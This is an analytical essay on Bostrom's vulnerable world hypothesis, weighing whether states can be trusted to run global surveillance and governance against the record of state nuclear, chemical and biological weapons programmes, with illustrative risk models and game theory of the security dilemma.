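# Can states be trusted to govern dangerous technologies? Global oversight proposals and the record of state weapons programmes

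## What the oversight proposals ask of states

Proposals for global oversight of dangerous technologies start from the fear that some inventions may be too destructive for the world's present political arrangements to contain. They would give states, or a world authority that states create, much greater powers to watch people, laboratories and other governments, and to stop forbidden work before it harms anyone. The idea is about as old as the atomic bomb. Its fullest recent statement is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published in the journal *Global Policy* in 2019 by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Critics object that such proposals assume states can be trusted, and governments did build the nuclear, chemical and biological arsenals of the last century.

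### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way of putting them back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest have been shades of grey (moderately harmful or mixed blessings). A black ball would be a technology that, invariably or by default, destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck because he does not think humanity has been especially careful or wise about technology.

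Bostrom rewrites the history of nuclear weapons to show what a black ball might look like. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Turning that idea into a bomb proved to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so difficult and expensive to produce that, as far as anyone knows, only states have ever had the weapon. In Bostrom's alternative history, which he calls "easy nukes", anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

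In Bostrom's scenario, Szilard cannot keep his discovery secret. If he asks his colleagues to stop publishing without giving a reason, few will listen, and if he gives the reason, he spreads the secret. Even if he persuaded the American government to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories, students and dismissed lecturers would guess why, somebody would publish the reason, and scientists abroad would in any case discover it for themselves. In Bostrom's optimistic version, after the loss of a few cities, governments might try to confiscate all glass and batteries, using police raids on homes, paid informers and on-the-spot execution of anyone who kept some. In the pessimistic version, order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

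Physics, and no government's policy, made fissile material hard to produce. The next dangerous discovery may come without that protection.

### The hypothesis and its terms

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

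He defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for over a decade. In 2019 a 15 per cent death toll would have meant well over a billion deaths. As a share of population, that is more than twice the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and the world economy recovered most of the loss within a few years.

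Bostrom sets the threshold below human extinction, though he also defines a variant of the hypothesis that requires it. He chose the lower threshold because he wants to know when the harm would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. He thinks that even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region. The lower threshold makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, but it also leaves his argument with less harm to weigh against the dangers of the remedies.

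The semi-anarchic default condition is Bostrom's description of the world as it is, and it has three features:

- Limited preventive policing. Preventive policing is the power of a state to detect and stop a forbidden act before anyone carries it out. No state can do this reliably enough to make such acts virtually impossible for an individual or small group, even when more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose them.
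- Limited global governance. States have no reliable way of solving coordination problems among themselves, least of all where vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motives. Many people and governments act largely for money, power, status or comfort. A few actors, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

The anarchy is "semi" because it is a matter of degree, and Bostrom finds it within states as well as between them. Even well-run countries have some murders. A society can live with them when each murderer kills one or two people, but could not if each could kill everyone in a city.

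### Who does the damage

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities into four types, and they differ most usefully in who causes the harm.

In Type-1 vulnerabilities, individuals and small groups cause the devastation. The main example is "easy nukes", in which hundreds of people acting separately would each destroy a city, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, or for extortion, though none could end civilization alone. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon despite any threat of punishment, which is at least 7,700 people in a world of 7.7 billion. The easier the weapon is to use, the less destructive each use has to be for the combined damage to devastate civilization. If a semi-skilled team of five needed a year to produce one small, bulky nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could release a disease that killed billions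 after a year's work, Bostrom expects that civilization would probably last only a few years.

In Type-2a, the harm comes from states or other actors with comparable power. Bostrom's example, "safe first strike", changes a few technical facts about the Cold War. By the mid-1960s each superpower could absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate, partly because neither was thought able to find all of the other's missile submarines. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whoever fired first would have come through relatively unharmed, and each side would have known that the other knew it. Ordinary fear would then have been enough to make either side strike first, even if nobody was mad or wished for the end of the world.

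In Type-2b cases, almost everyone is responsible for the harm. In the "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it really is, so the world faces warming of 15 or 20 degrees Celsius rather than the roughly three degrees actually forecast. Each driver or factory owner benefits from emitting a negligible amount, but their combined emissions are devastating.

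In Type-0, the destruction is accidental. In Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" example, a physics experiment sets off a reaction that turns the planet into an exotic form of matter called strange matter. Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. Scientists expected the American Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had misjudged how one of the bomb's ingredients would behave.

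The line between an accident and a race can be fine. Bostrom imagines that the builders of the first atomic bomb had found a 1 per cent chance that it would ignite the atmosphere, but went ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. He classes this case as Type-2a, which concerns states, because rivalry would have driven the decision. A Type-0 disaster is one that the people in charge would have caused by accident even if they had all been cooperating.

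### Why restraint and better motives fall short

Bostrom lists four possible responses: restrict technological development, change the mix of human motives, build extremely effective preventive policing, or build effective global governance. He thinks the first two can help a little.

A general halt to technology would require people nearly everywhere to stop inventing. Bostrom considers this unrealistic, and so harmful if it did happen that he would count the permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. He prefers differential technological development, in which funders and scientists slow dangerous lines of work and speed up protective ones, such as monitoring disease outbreaks, so that defences arrive before the weapons or soon after. This gains time but offers no lasting solution where defence stays much harder than attack, as may be true of nuclear weapons.

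Even a large change in people's motives may reduce the risk only slightly. If a single willing person is enough to cause the disaster, shrinking the apocalyptic residual achieves nothing until it reaches zero. In general, nobody knows how many willing people a given black ball would require, and Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. Halving the residual shifts it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. This removes about 10 per cent of the risk if the uncertainty covers three orders of magnitude and 5 per cent if it covers six, which matches Bostrom's own figures.

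Bostrom makes a similar calculation for Type-2b. He considers an action that saves each person who performs it a fraction *X* of their annual income, but devastates civilization if half the world performs it. He guesses that an *X* of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half of humanity. Even if people became so much more altruistic that it took 2 per cent to tempt them, the change would prevent devastation only if the gain fell between the two figures.

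Bostrom expects that making states more peaceable would be difficult, but less difficult than converting almost every member of the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Only a handful of states could launch a devastating first strike, so it would help a good deal if even a few of them became more peaceable. He remarks that the first-strike scenario would be much less alarming between countries that regard each other as Finland and Sweden do.

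Narrower measures also have gaps. Secrecy fails once somebody else makes the same discovery, controls on materials fail when the materials are already widely available, and deterrence fails against people who do not mind being caught.

### What policing and governance would require

The remaining options are policing and governance. To address Type-1 vulnerabilities, states would have to monitor their citizens closely enough to intercept anybody who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction, including people whom no penalty would deter. Domestic surveillance is little use against Type-2a vulnerabilities, because the state itself is the danger. It may even make matters worse, since Bostrom observes that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on the modern state's ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. For Type-2a, he calls for a body that can hold states to an agreement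 even when they have strong incentives to break it or never to sign. This body could order every nuclear weapon dismantled and send inspectors, or it could keep its own arsenal to use against any state that tried to rearm.

Some cases need both remedies. If one malicious release of a pathogen could kill billions, a single country without adequate surveillance would endanger all the others. Bostrom says that a state which refused to install it, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would be a "delinquent member of the international community", comparable to a failed state that shelters pirates. He writes that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, one superpower would suffice if it were dominant enough to impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency. The hypothesis does not require the enforcing power to be democratic or fully legitimate.

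Bostrom illustrates the policing half with a "High-tech Panopticon", a name that recalls Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. In this scenario, everybody wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name, around the neck. The tag has cameras and microphones that point in all directions, and software interprets its encrypted feed in real time. When the software detects something suspicious, it passes the feed to a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. The system blurs intimate body parts, hides identities until an investigation needs them, and monitors the officers too.

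Bostrom says that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, the whole world could be under this system for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Whether that is right depends on the measure of GDP, which he does not name. Covering the 7.7 billion people of 2019 would cost about $1.08 trillion a year, so world GDP would have to exceed $108 trillion. It was comfortably above that at purchasing power parity, which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries. At market exchange rates it was under $90 trillion, and the system would cost about 1.2 per cent of it. Purchasing power parity suits the wages of monitoring staff reasonably well, but cameras and data centres trade at world prices. The choice of measure hardly matters to the argument; it matters more that $140 is a hypothetical price, not based on any estimate of what the tags, computing and officers would cost.

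A system like this would take years to build, but a dangerous discovery might give only days or hours of warning. Bostrom therefore considers building it early and leaving it mostly switched off. He admits that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests designs in which several independent parties must consent before anyone can use the data.

He does not say that the world should do any of this. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis counts in favour of stronger policing and governance roughly in proportion to how probable it is. He also names some of the dangers of such measures, including despots whom no rebellion could remove and a world government that falls into the wrong hands, but he does not judge the overall balance.

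### An older warning, and three treaties

EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, an encyclopedia entry on a website for the effective altruism movement, traces an early and less exact form of Bostrom's idea to the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was writing about the atomic bomb within three days of Hiroshima. In *The Atomic Bomb*, Russell (1945) wrote that "Either war or civilization must end." He argued that ending war would take an international authority with the sole power to make the new weapons, control of all uranium, and enough armed force to protect both. He feared that this was Utopian, and predicted that the United States and the Soviet Union would each refuse, saying the other could not be trusted.

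That November he asked the House of Lords whether a scientific society could continue to exist or must destroy itself (Hansard, 1945). He had no faith in "paper prohibitions", because a country that expected war would lose more by obeying one than by breaking it. He also doubted that the new United Nations could hold the bomb, since whoever held it had to be strong enough to fight a great power. The next speaker, Viscount Maugham, wanted to place the bomb with "trustees for humanity". If the United Nations would not take on the task, he preferred the United States, which he said could be trusted in the matter "for ever".

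Russell proposed a power above states to address a danger that comes from states themselves, the kind Bostrom would later call Type-2a. Governments never created such a power. After the 1946 plans for international control of atomic energy failed, they turned to treaties that each cover one class of weapon.

- The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 5 March 1970, forbids the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 to help others acquire nuclear weapons, and binds the other parties not to make or seek them, according to CVCE's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1 July 1968)*, a page from a digital archive of European history.
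- The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 26 March 1975, bans the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition and transfer of biological and toxin weapons, as the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs sets out in UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*.
- The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 29 April 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons, in the summary by its implementing body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, or OPCW (2005), and NTI, an American non-profit group that works on weapons of mass destruction, adds that members must destroy the stocks they have.

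Nearly every state has joined all three. Such treaties fall far short of the authority that Russell wanted. The BWC, for example, leaves each government to enforce the ban on its own territory, and allows a government to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

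## Whether the case for oversight assumes trustworthy states

Critics of global oversight object that it would put the protection of humanity in the hands of the bodies that built the most destructive weapons. The objection has three steps:

1. States would operate the remedies. Each government would run preventive policing on its own territory, and global governance would fall to a body made up of states, or to one very powerful state.
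2. States are themselves among the actors who could devastate civilization.
3. The remedies therefore work only if something keeps states aligned, so that what they do serves the interests of humanity, including people abroad and people not yet born.

The conclusion does not follow from the argument as it stands. A police force with some criminals in its ranks may still prevent more crime than it commits, and a surveillance system run by a dangerous state might likewise remove more danger than it adds. To reach the conclusion, a critic has to show that, without alignment, the new powers would increase the danger from states by at least as much as they reduced the danger from everyone else.

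### Four kinds of trust

Calling a state trustworthy involves at least four claims about it, some of which may be true while others are false.

- Purpose. The state wants what humanity needs.
- Candour. It keeps its commitments and reports truthfully on them.
- Care. It does not turn dangerous means on people under its control.
- Control. It keeps command of the weapons, materials and information it holds.

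Bostrom himself describes cases that cast doubt on states' purposes and on their control of their weapons. After Szilard and Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear fission, the American government set out to build the bomb as fast as it could, and dropped it on Japanese cities as soon as it was ready. Many of the scientists had justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, yet they carried on after Germany's defeat. Most of them favoured international control, but they had little say. Soviet control of nuclear weapons was in doubt in August 1991, when the leaders of the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev at one point held all three of the country's nuclear briefcases, the portable equipment for authorising a launch.

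The remedies need different kinds of trust. Preventive policing needs care most of all, because the state has power over the people it watches. It also needs good purpose. Bostrom's argument supports stopping only acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, but the microphones around people's necks would pick up plans for a strike or a protest just as well as plans for a bomb. Candour matters little if the harm stays within the country, but it matters a great deal in Bostrom's pathogen case, where every country would rely on all the others to run their systems properly.

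An arms treaty depends mainly on governments being candid. Because nobody expects them to be candid enough, treaties rely on verification, the inspections, measurements and declarations that the parties use to check one another's compliance. A treaty depends less on good intentions, since even a selfish government will keep its word if it expects inspectors to catch it cheating and other states to punish it. But a treaty also requires governments to have some control over their own stocks, because a government that has lost track of them cannot declare them truthfully.

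A global body that kept its own nuclear arsenal would itself need control and good purpose. If it also supervised policing everywhere, it would need care, because everyone alive would be under its power. Bostrom thinks a dominant superpower could in theory do the job, but it would have to satisfy all four assumptions by itself, with no other state strong enough to correct it.

### What Bostrom concedes

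Bostrom accepts that states are dangerous and that they would carry out the remedies. He counts governments among the actors with diverse motives, and in his Type-2a vulnerabilities it is mainly states that would cause the harm.

Bostrom even considers governments that reach the threshold of devastation by killing their own people. At present mass killing usually harms a ruler more than it helps, because it provokes revolts and wrecks the economy. He imagines that an AI police force able to put down any resistance, and robots able to replace human workers, might remove both restraints. He takes some comfort in such a ruler also having less reason to kill, since the police force would keep the ruler in power anyway and a small part of a much larger national income would give every citizen a high standard of living. This may be reassuring about rulers who kill for power or resources, but not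 about those who kill out of hatred or ideology.

His warning that domestic surveillance may worsen conflict between states applies as long as the world has no reliable way to settle their disputes. Even then, he thinks better monitoring could conceivably help, for example by making arms-reduction treaties easier to verify. He also allows that leaders with such powers might become either more or less prone to foolish decisions that end in accidents.

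Bostrom would dispute the word "only" in the conclusion. He writes that even if a surveillance project made totalitarian rule somewhat more likely, the risk might be worth taking if the project could stop small groups from destroying civilization. He adds that a well-meant project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by forestalling a more reckless one begun in a crisis. But he also notes that even a system that nobody corrupts might inspire other governments to build their own without the same democratic safeguards. Because his case compares dangers, it does not require him to believe that states are good.

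### Restraining states from above

A defender of oversight can answer more directly that global governance is meant to restrain states, so the danger from states is a reason to want it. On this view, the critic has objected only to policing, while Bostrom says that policing and global governance together would deal with most vulnerabilities.

The critic can reply that this only shifts the assumption of trustworthiness from states to a global body. A body that could impose its will on any nation would itself need good purpose, candour, care and control, and no higher body could supply them if they were missing. Bostrom accepts the danger of capture, and also suspects that such a body's distance from ordinary people would make it more likely than a national government to drift away from the public interest.

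I think the rejoinder is right about a single superpower but too hasty about a body with many members. A government that would never restrain itself may be willing to restrain its rivals, and if enough governments feel that way, they can set up a body that binds them all. Such a body needs members whose selfish aims conflict, which is a much weaker requirement than needing good members. It fails if the members collude or if one becomes strong enough to ignore the rest.

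A dominant superpower has no rival states to restrain it. Bostrom remarks that if one actor could impose its will on all the others, a weak or latent form of global governance would presumably already exist. But such a power could govern in that sense without wanting anything humanity needs.

Timing is also a problem. The defender's answer works if policing and global governance arrive together, but Bostrom sees a much faster and more robust trend towards states that can monitor their own citizens than towards effective global governance. If that continues, the world would spend years, or perhaps a very long time, with policing but without effective global governance, a situation that Bostrom fears may make conflict between states worse.

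### Emergency powers

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticise the vulnerable world hypothesis for what governments might do with it. Both study existential risk, and Cremer worked at Bostrom's institute when they released an earlier version in 2021. They argue that fear is a powerful justification for emergency powers, and that governments often keep these powers after the emergency. They call this habit the "Stomp Reflex". They consider no fear greater than that of human extinction, and think an aspiring autocrat could easily use the idea of a vulnerable world to justify undermining democratic institutions.

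Cremer and Kemp's examples are mostly American. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they regard its provisions as the foundation of the present American surveillance network. The threat of sudden nuclear war served to justify giving the president alone the power to launch a nuclear attack, and to justify a great expansion of military secrecy. As far as they can see, that secrecy did little to stop the weapons from spreading. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where the executive had more emergency powers and used them, even after the researchers allowed for the severity of the disaster. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because governments that handle disasters badly may also be quicker to use emergency powers, so the powers need not have caused the deaths.

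The Patriot Act is better evidence, but it can support either side. It shows how quickly a frightened government can extend its powers, as Cremer and Kemp say. Bostrom could reply that this is why he prefers safeguards designed in advance.

Cremer and Kemp also object to the choice of overseer. They call the main creators of catastrophic hazards "Agents of Doom", and name military-industrial complexes, enormous technology firms and powerful states. These groups often control the surveillance too. This is the bluntest form of the three-step objection, and it suggests that a government-run system will be weakest against the government's own laboratories, because the officers who watch the screens work for the people they would have to stop.

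Bostrom's defenders reply that his critics misread him as recommending what he only said a vulnerable world would need. They are right about what the paper says. Cremer and Kemp describe mass surveillance and extreme policing as his "preferred solution", but he leaves open both whether the hypothesis is true and whether the remedies would be worth their dangers. The sentence about worldwide surveillance in the paper's summary is also conditional, stating what civilization would need if it wanted a general defence against one type of invention.

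However, that summary appears under the heading "Policy Implications" in a policy journal. Cremer and Kemp point out that a 2021 article for general readers contained advice that anyone with influence over policing or global governance should consider that fundamental changes in those areas might be the only way to stabilise civilization. Bostrom writes in the paper that he will say "almost nothing about the potential downsides", partly because they are already well known. A philosopher may be entitled to leave the downsides to others, but a minister who wanted new powers could quote the summary accurately without mentioning the dangers. The paper is therefore still open to criticism for how governments might use it, although most of the criticism of what Bostrom meant fails.

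Cremer and Kemp would rather the world stopped developing some dangerous technologies, and they think Bostrom and others give up on this too soon. They cite weather modification, which the United States used in the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 convention banned hostile use of such techniques and seems to have curtailed further research. Bostrom accepts limited bans of this kind and rejects only a general halt, so the disagreement is about how far bans can go. A ban that works removes the need for people to wear cameras, but it still depends on honesty between states, because each has to believe that the others have stopped.

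### A power to deflect is a power to aim

In the 1990s the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro raised a version of the same problem about asteroids. A state that could deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could also deflect a harmless one towards it. Impacts big enough to threaten civilization are extremely rare, so they worried that misuse of the technology might be a greater danger than the asteroids themselves. Deflecting meteors can close a natural vulnerability, as Bostrom says, but whether it makes the world safer depends on who controls the technology and how likely an impact was without it.

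The same is true of surveillance. To find a person who is secretly preparing a weapon, a government needs to know what everyone is doing, so it will also know where its opponents are. Whether such a power is worth having depends on how much danger it removes and how much it creates.

### A break-even calculation

A small model makes this comparison explicit. Its figures are purely illustrative, and nobody should read them as estimates.

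Let *a* be the chance in any year that small groups devastate civilization, and *b* the chance that states do. Without oversight the total yearly risk is roughly *a* + *b*. Suppose that oversight removes a share *e* of the danger from small groups, and multiplies the danger from states by *m*. The total becomes (1 − *e*)·*a* + *m*·*b*. This is lower than before only if

*e*·*a* > (*m* − 1)·*b*

The left side is the danger oversight removes, and the right side is the danger it adds. The two are equal when *m* = 1 + *e*·*a*/*b*.

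Take *a* = 0.2 per cent, *b* = 0.1 per cent and *e* = 0.9, so that small groups are twice as dangerous as states and oversight stops nine-tenths of the danger they pose. The break-even value of *m* is then 2.8. If the yearly risk is *r*, the risk over a century is 1 − (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰, which gives these results:

| Danger from states under oversight | Total yearly risk | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|
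| No oversight, for comparison | 0.30% | 26% |
| Halved (*m* = 0.5) | 0.07% | 7% |
| Unchanged (*m* = 1) | 0.12% | 11% |
| Doubled (*m* = 2) | 0.22% | 20% |
| Break-even (*m* = 2.8) | 0.30% | 26% |
| Quadrupled (*m* = 4) | 0.42% | 34% |

With these numbers, the claim that oversight works only if states are aligned is too strong. Oversight that made states twice as dangerous would still reduce the century's risk from 26 to 20 per cent. It could also reduce risk when we are unsure how states will behave. If *m* were equally likely to be 1 or 4, the average risk would be about 23 per cent, still slightly better than with no oversight. But the critic's worry is serious, because a fourfold increase would raise the risk to 34 per cent. The top rows also show why Bostrom wants global governance as well as policing. If governance restrained states, *m* would fall below 1 and the gain would be much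 larger.

The result depends heavily on the ratio of *a* to *b*. If small groups were half as dangerous as states instead of twice as dangerous, the break-even point would fall from 2.8 to 1.45, and a fairly modest abuse of the new powers would cancel the benefit. Perfect surveillance, with *e* = 1, would raise the break-even point only from 2.8 to 3. The ratio has to be estimated from history and from judgments about future technology.

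It would change completely if small teams could release the kind of disease Bostrom imagines. A yearly risk of 20 per cent from small groups would fit his guess that civilization would then last only a few years. With *b* and *e* as before, the break-even *m* is then 181, so almost any government with the power to prevent such attacks would be better than none. His conditional describes this situation, in which the case for oversight hardly depends on states being trustworthy.

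Even then, the system would have to be nearly perfect, which is the kind an abusive government would most like to own. A system that stopped nine-tenths of the danger would still leave a yearly risk of 2 per cent from small groups, or about 87 per cent over a century. Governments might also have to build the system before the discovery, for the timing reasons Bostrom gives. People would then live with any added danger from their governments in the years before it, when the danger from small groups was still low and the balance between the two dangers much closer.

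### What the model leaves out

The model treats *e* and *m* as separate quantities, but the same cameras and police would probably raise both. It also counts only the devastation of civilization, so a government that used the system to jail every journalist would not add to *b*, and neither would a permanent tyranny that never caused a great massacre. The model also omits the benefits that Bostrom expects from effective surveillance, such as less crime and more trust between strangers. And because *m* multiplies a danger that already exists, it cannot represent a new one. Before anyone could move asteroids, the danger that a state would aim one at its enemies was zero, and it would remain zero in the model whatever the value of *m*.

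The case for oversight also leaves out disasters that nobody chooses. *The fragile world hypothesis* (Manheim, 2020) suggests that a certain kind of complexity makes societies fragile, and that this fragility may be inevitable. According to the EA Forum topic page *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises*, which takes its wording from Manheim, continued technological development makes systems ever more fragile, until a shock big enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. He regards this as a special case of Bostrom's vulnerable world. A remedy built around surveillance is poorly suited to such a collapse, because police can intercept a person preparing an attack, whereas a chain of failures in power, food and finance may have no culprit. A worldwide monitoring system would also be one more complex system on which everyone depended.

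Cremer and Kemp give an example of how such dependence could go wrong. Spraying aerosols into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet may look fairly safe while it continues. But if a war or a volcanic eruption disabled the spraying system for long enough, the warming it had masked would arrive very quickly, an effect known as termination shock. Oversight could create a similar dependence. Bostrom says that effective policing and global governance would make it safe to continue technological development even in a vulnerable world. If the world acted on this claim, it would acquire technologies that it could survive only under constant supervision. In the model, *a* would keep rising while *e* protected people from it, and a coup or civil war that shut down the monitoring stations would expose them to all of it at once.

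## Why states build weapons that endanger everyone

A government may build a weapon able to kill millions of foreigners out of fear, for votes, for prestige or to repress its own people, and the way to stop it depends on the motive. A frightened government might stop if somebody could reassure it, while one that wants an advantage will stop only under pressure.

### The security dilemma

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for a problem states face because no authority stands above them. When one state arms for its own safety, its neighbours feel less safe and arm in response, which leaves all of them poorer and in more danger. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) worked out when states can escape it. He points out that bars on the windows protect a house without threatening the neighbours, whereas a navy large enough to protect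 a country's shipping can also raid other countries' coasts.

Jervis compares two games in which two states, A and B, each choose to hold back or arm. Each cell below gives A's payoff, then B's, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

The stag hunt takes its name from a story of Rousseau's, in which hunters can trap a stag only if every one of them stays at his post and ignores the passing rabbits:

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B arms |
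|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A arms | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The prisoner's dilemma differs only in that a state would most like to be armed while its rival is not:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Jervis uses the numbers only as rankings, but the difference is easier to see if they are treated as quantities. If A believes that B will hold back with probability *q*, then in the stag hunt A's expected payoff is 4*q* + (1 − *q*) from holding back and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from arming. A should therefore hold back whenever *q* is above one half. Neither state gains by arming when the other holds back, so anything that makes each more confident of the other, such as an inspector's report, can be enough to keep both from arming.

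In the prisoner's dilemma, A scores one point more by arming, whatever B does. A therefore has no reason to keep a promise not to arm, even if it is certain that B will keep its own. Somebody has to change the payoffs, for example by punishing a state that arms. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d* and the penalty is *F* points, holding back becomes the better choice once *d*·*F* is greater than 1. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty must be more than 2 points.

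Repeated interaction can partly replace an enforcer. Suppose each state holds back until the other arms, and then arms for good. A state that cheats gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 3 every time, so it ends up worse off if it values each round more than half as much as the one before. This works only if states can tell cooperation from cheating. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) also stresses this condition. Repetition fails to deter cheating if one side can win outright in the first round, because the loser never gets the chance to retaliate.

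The fear of such a defeat can prevent cooperation even in a stag hunt. If the payoff for holding back alone falls from 1 to −6, A needs to be about 89 per cent sure that B will also hold back, instead of 50 per cent. Jervis thinks this fear drives the security dilemma more than anything else, and cites the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed the United States would still be safe if the Soviet Union got the weapon first, while supporters thought catastrophe would then be almost certain. The two sides could have disagreed about the bomb even if they agreed entirely about Soviet intentions.

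Leaders can also overlook the option of mutual restraint or misjudge their rivals' intentions. A British army memorandum of 1903 compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. As Jervis notes, it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build one, which would have saved both countries money. Governments that know their own intentions are peaceful often assume that their rivals know it too, and take any objection to their weapons as proof of hostility. Underestimating a rival's hostility is just as dangerous. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom a fair settlement would satisfy.

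*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) argues that both games are usually inadequate models of international conflict. They leave out a lot by allowing only two players and two choices, and nobody can look up a government's real payoffs. Still, the games show that an arms race is poor evidence of bad intentions, because two states that want peace above all can end up arming against each other, just as two that want to dominate each other can.

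### Who bears the harm

Neither table includes harm to the rest of humanity. If two states blunder into a war that ruins the harvests of a hundred others, the two states' payoffs leave out most of the damage. Economists call harm to people outside a decision a negative externality.

Suppose a weapon gives the state that builds it a benefit *G* but creates a probability *p* of a catastrophe that does harm *H* to the world. The expected harm is *p*·*H*. If the state's own people bear only a share *s* of that harm, and the government counts only their share, it will build the weapon whenever *G* > *p*·*s*·*H*. For the world, the weapon is worth building only if *G* > *p*·*H*. The state will therefore build a weapon whose benefit falls between *p*·*s*·*H* and *p*·*H*, even though the expected harm to the world exceeds the benefit.

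The United States has roughly 4 per cent of the world's population, which makes its share, *s*, about 0.04. If the weapon brings a 0.1 per cent chance of a disaster that kills a billion people, the expected toll is 1 million deaths, including 40,000 of the builder's own citizens. A government that expected the weapon to save 100,000 of its people would go ahead, although the expected toll worldwide is ten times the number saved. It could make this decision without malice or miscalculation. With *s* at 0.04, the government's threshold is always one twenty-fifth of humanity's.

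A country's population share is a fair estimate of *s* when the harm spreads evenly, as it might if an engineered disease escaped from a laboratory. It is far too low an estimate for a nuclear war between the builders, because their own cities are the targets. A country that lost 150 million of the 400 million people killed in such a war would bear a share of 0.375. Nuclear powers therefore have a strong selfish reason to avoid fighting one another, but they have no such reason to avoid dangers that fall mainly on other people.

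The share drops again if the war changes the climate. Sandberg (2014), in *The five biggest threats to human existence*, writes that soot from burning cities could stop farming across much of the world for years and starve billions, though he calls the behaviour of the soot a major uncertainty. If famine killed another 2 billion people, 50 million of them in the country just described, that country's share would fall from 0.375 to about 0.08, because its own losses would rise by a third while the world's rose sixfold.

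The formula can overstate the benefit of a weapon, because it counts all of *G* as a gain for humanity even though security against a rival often comes at the rival's expense. It can also overstate the danger a builder adds, because it attributes all of *p* to that builder, although some of the danger would exist anyway if other states were about to build the same weapon. Every government in a race can argue that others would build the weapon anyway, often truthfully, but the danger still grows with each one that joins.

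It also treats a country as a single person weighing gains and losses. In reality, a few ministers, officers and scientists decide, and what they gain or lose may have little to do with the country's interest.

### Three reasons for wanting the bomb

In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (1996) sets out three explanations, which he calls the security, domestic politics and norms models.

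In the security model, states seek nuclear weapons because they face a grave threat that they cannot counter any other way. The Soviet Union is the clearest case. In August 1945, Stalin reportedly told the heads of his programme that Hiroshima had destroyed the balance of power and that a Soviet bomb would remove a great danger. Each new arsenal then frightened other states. Britain and France feared the Soviet Union, China feared the United States and later the Soviet Union as well, India feared China, and Pakistan feared India.

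Sagan accepts that this model explains more cases than either of the others. But he complains that scholars tend to start from a decision to build and work backwards until they find a threat that "must" have caused it. They also rely on the stated motives of leaders, who have good reason to claim they acted for the nation.

South Africa's official explanation for its nuclear weapons can be checked against the programme's dates. When President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme in 1993, he attributed it to Soviet expansion in the region and the Cuban forces that arrived in Angola from 1975. Yet South Africa's Atomic Energy Board had begun preliminary research in 1971, authorised by the minister of mines. It secretly tested a scale model in May 1974, and the prime minister approved building explosive devices later that year. Scientists from the programme said its original purpose was to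 make nuclear explosives for mining. The first device was too big for an aircraft to carry, which is hard to explain if the government had wanted a deterrent from the start.

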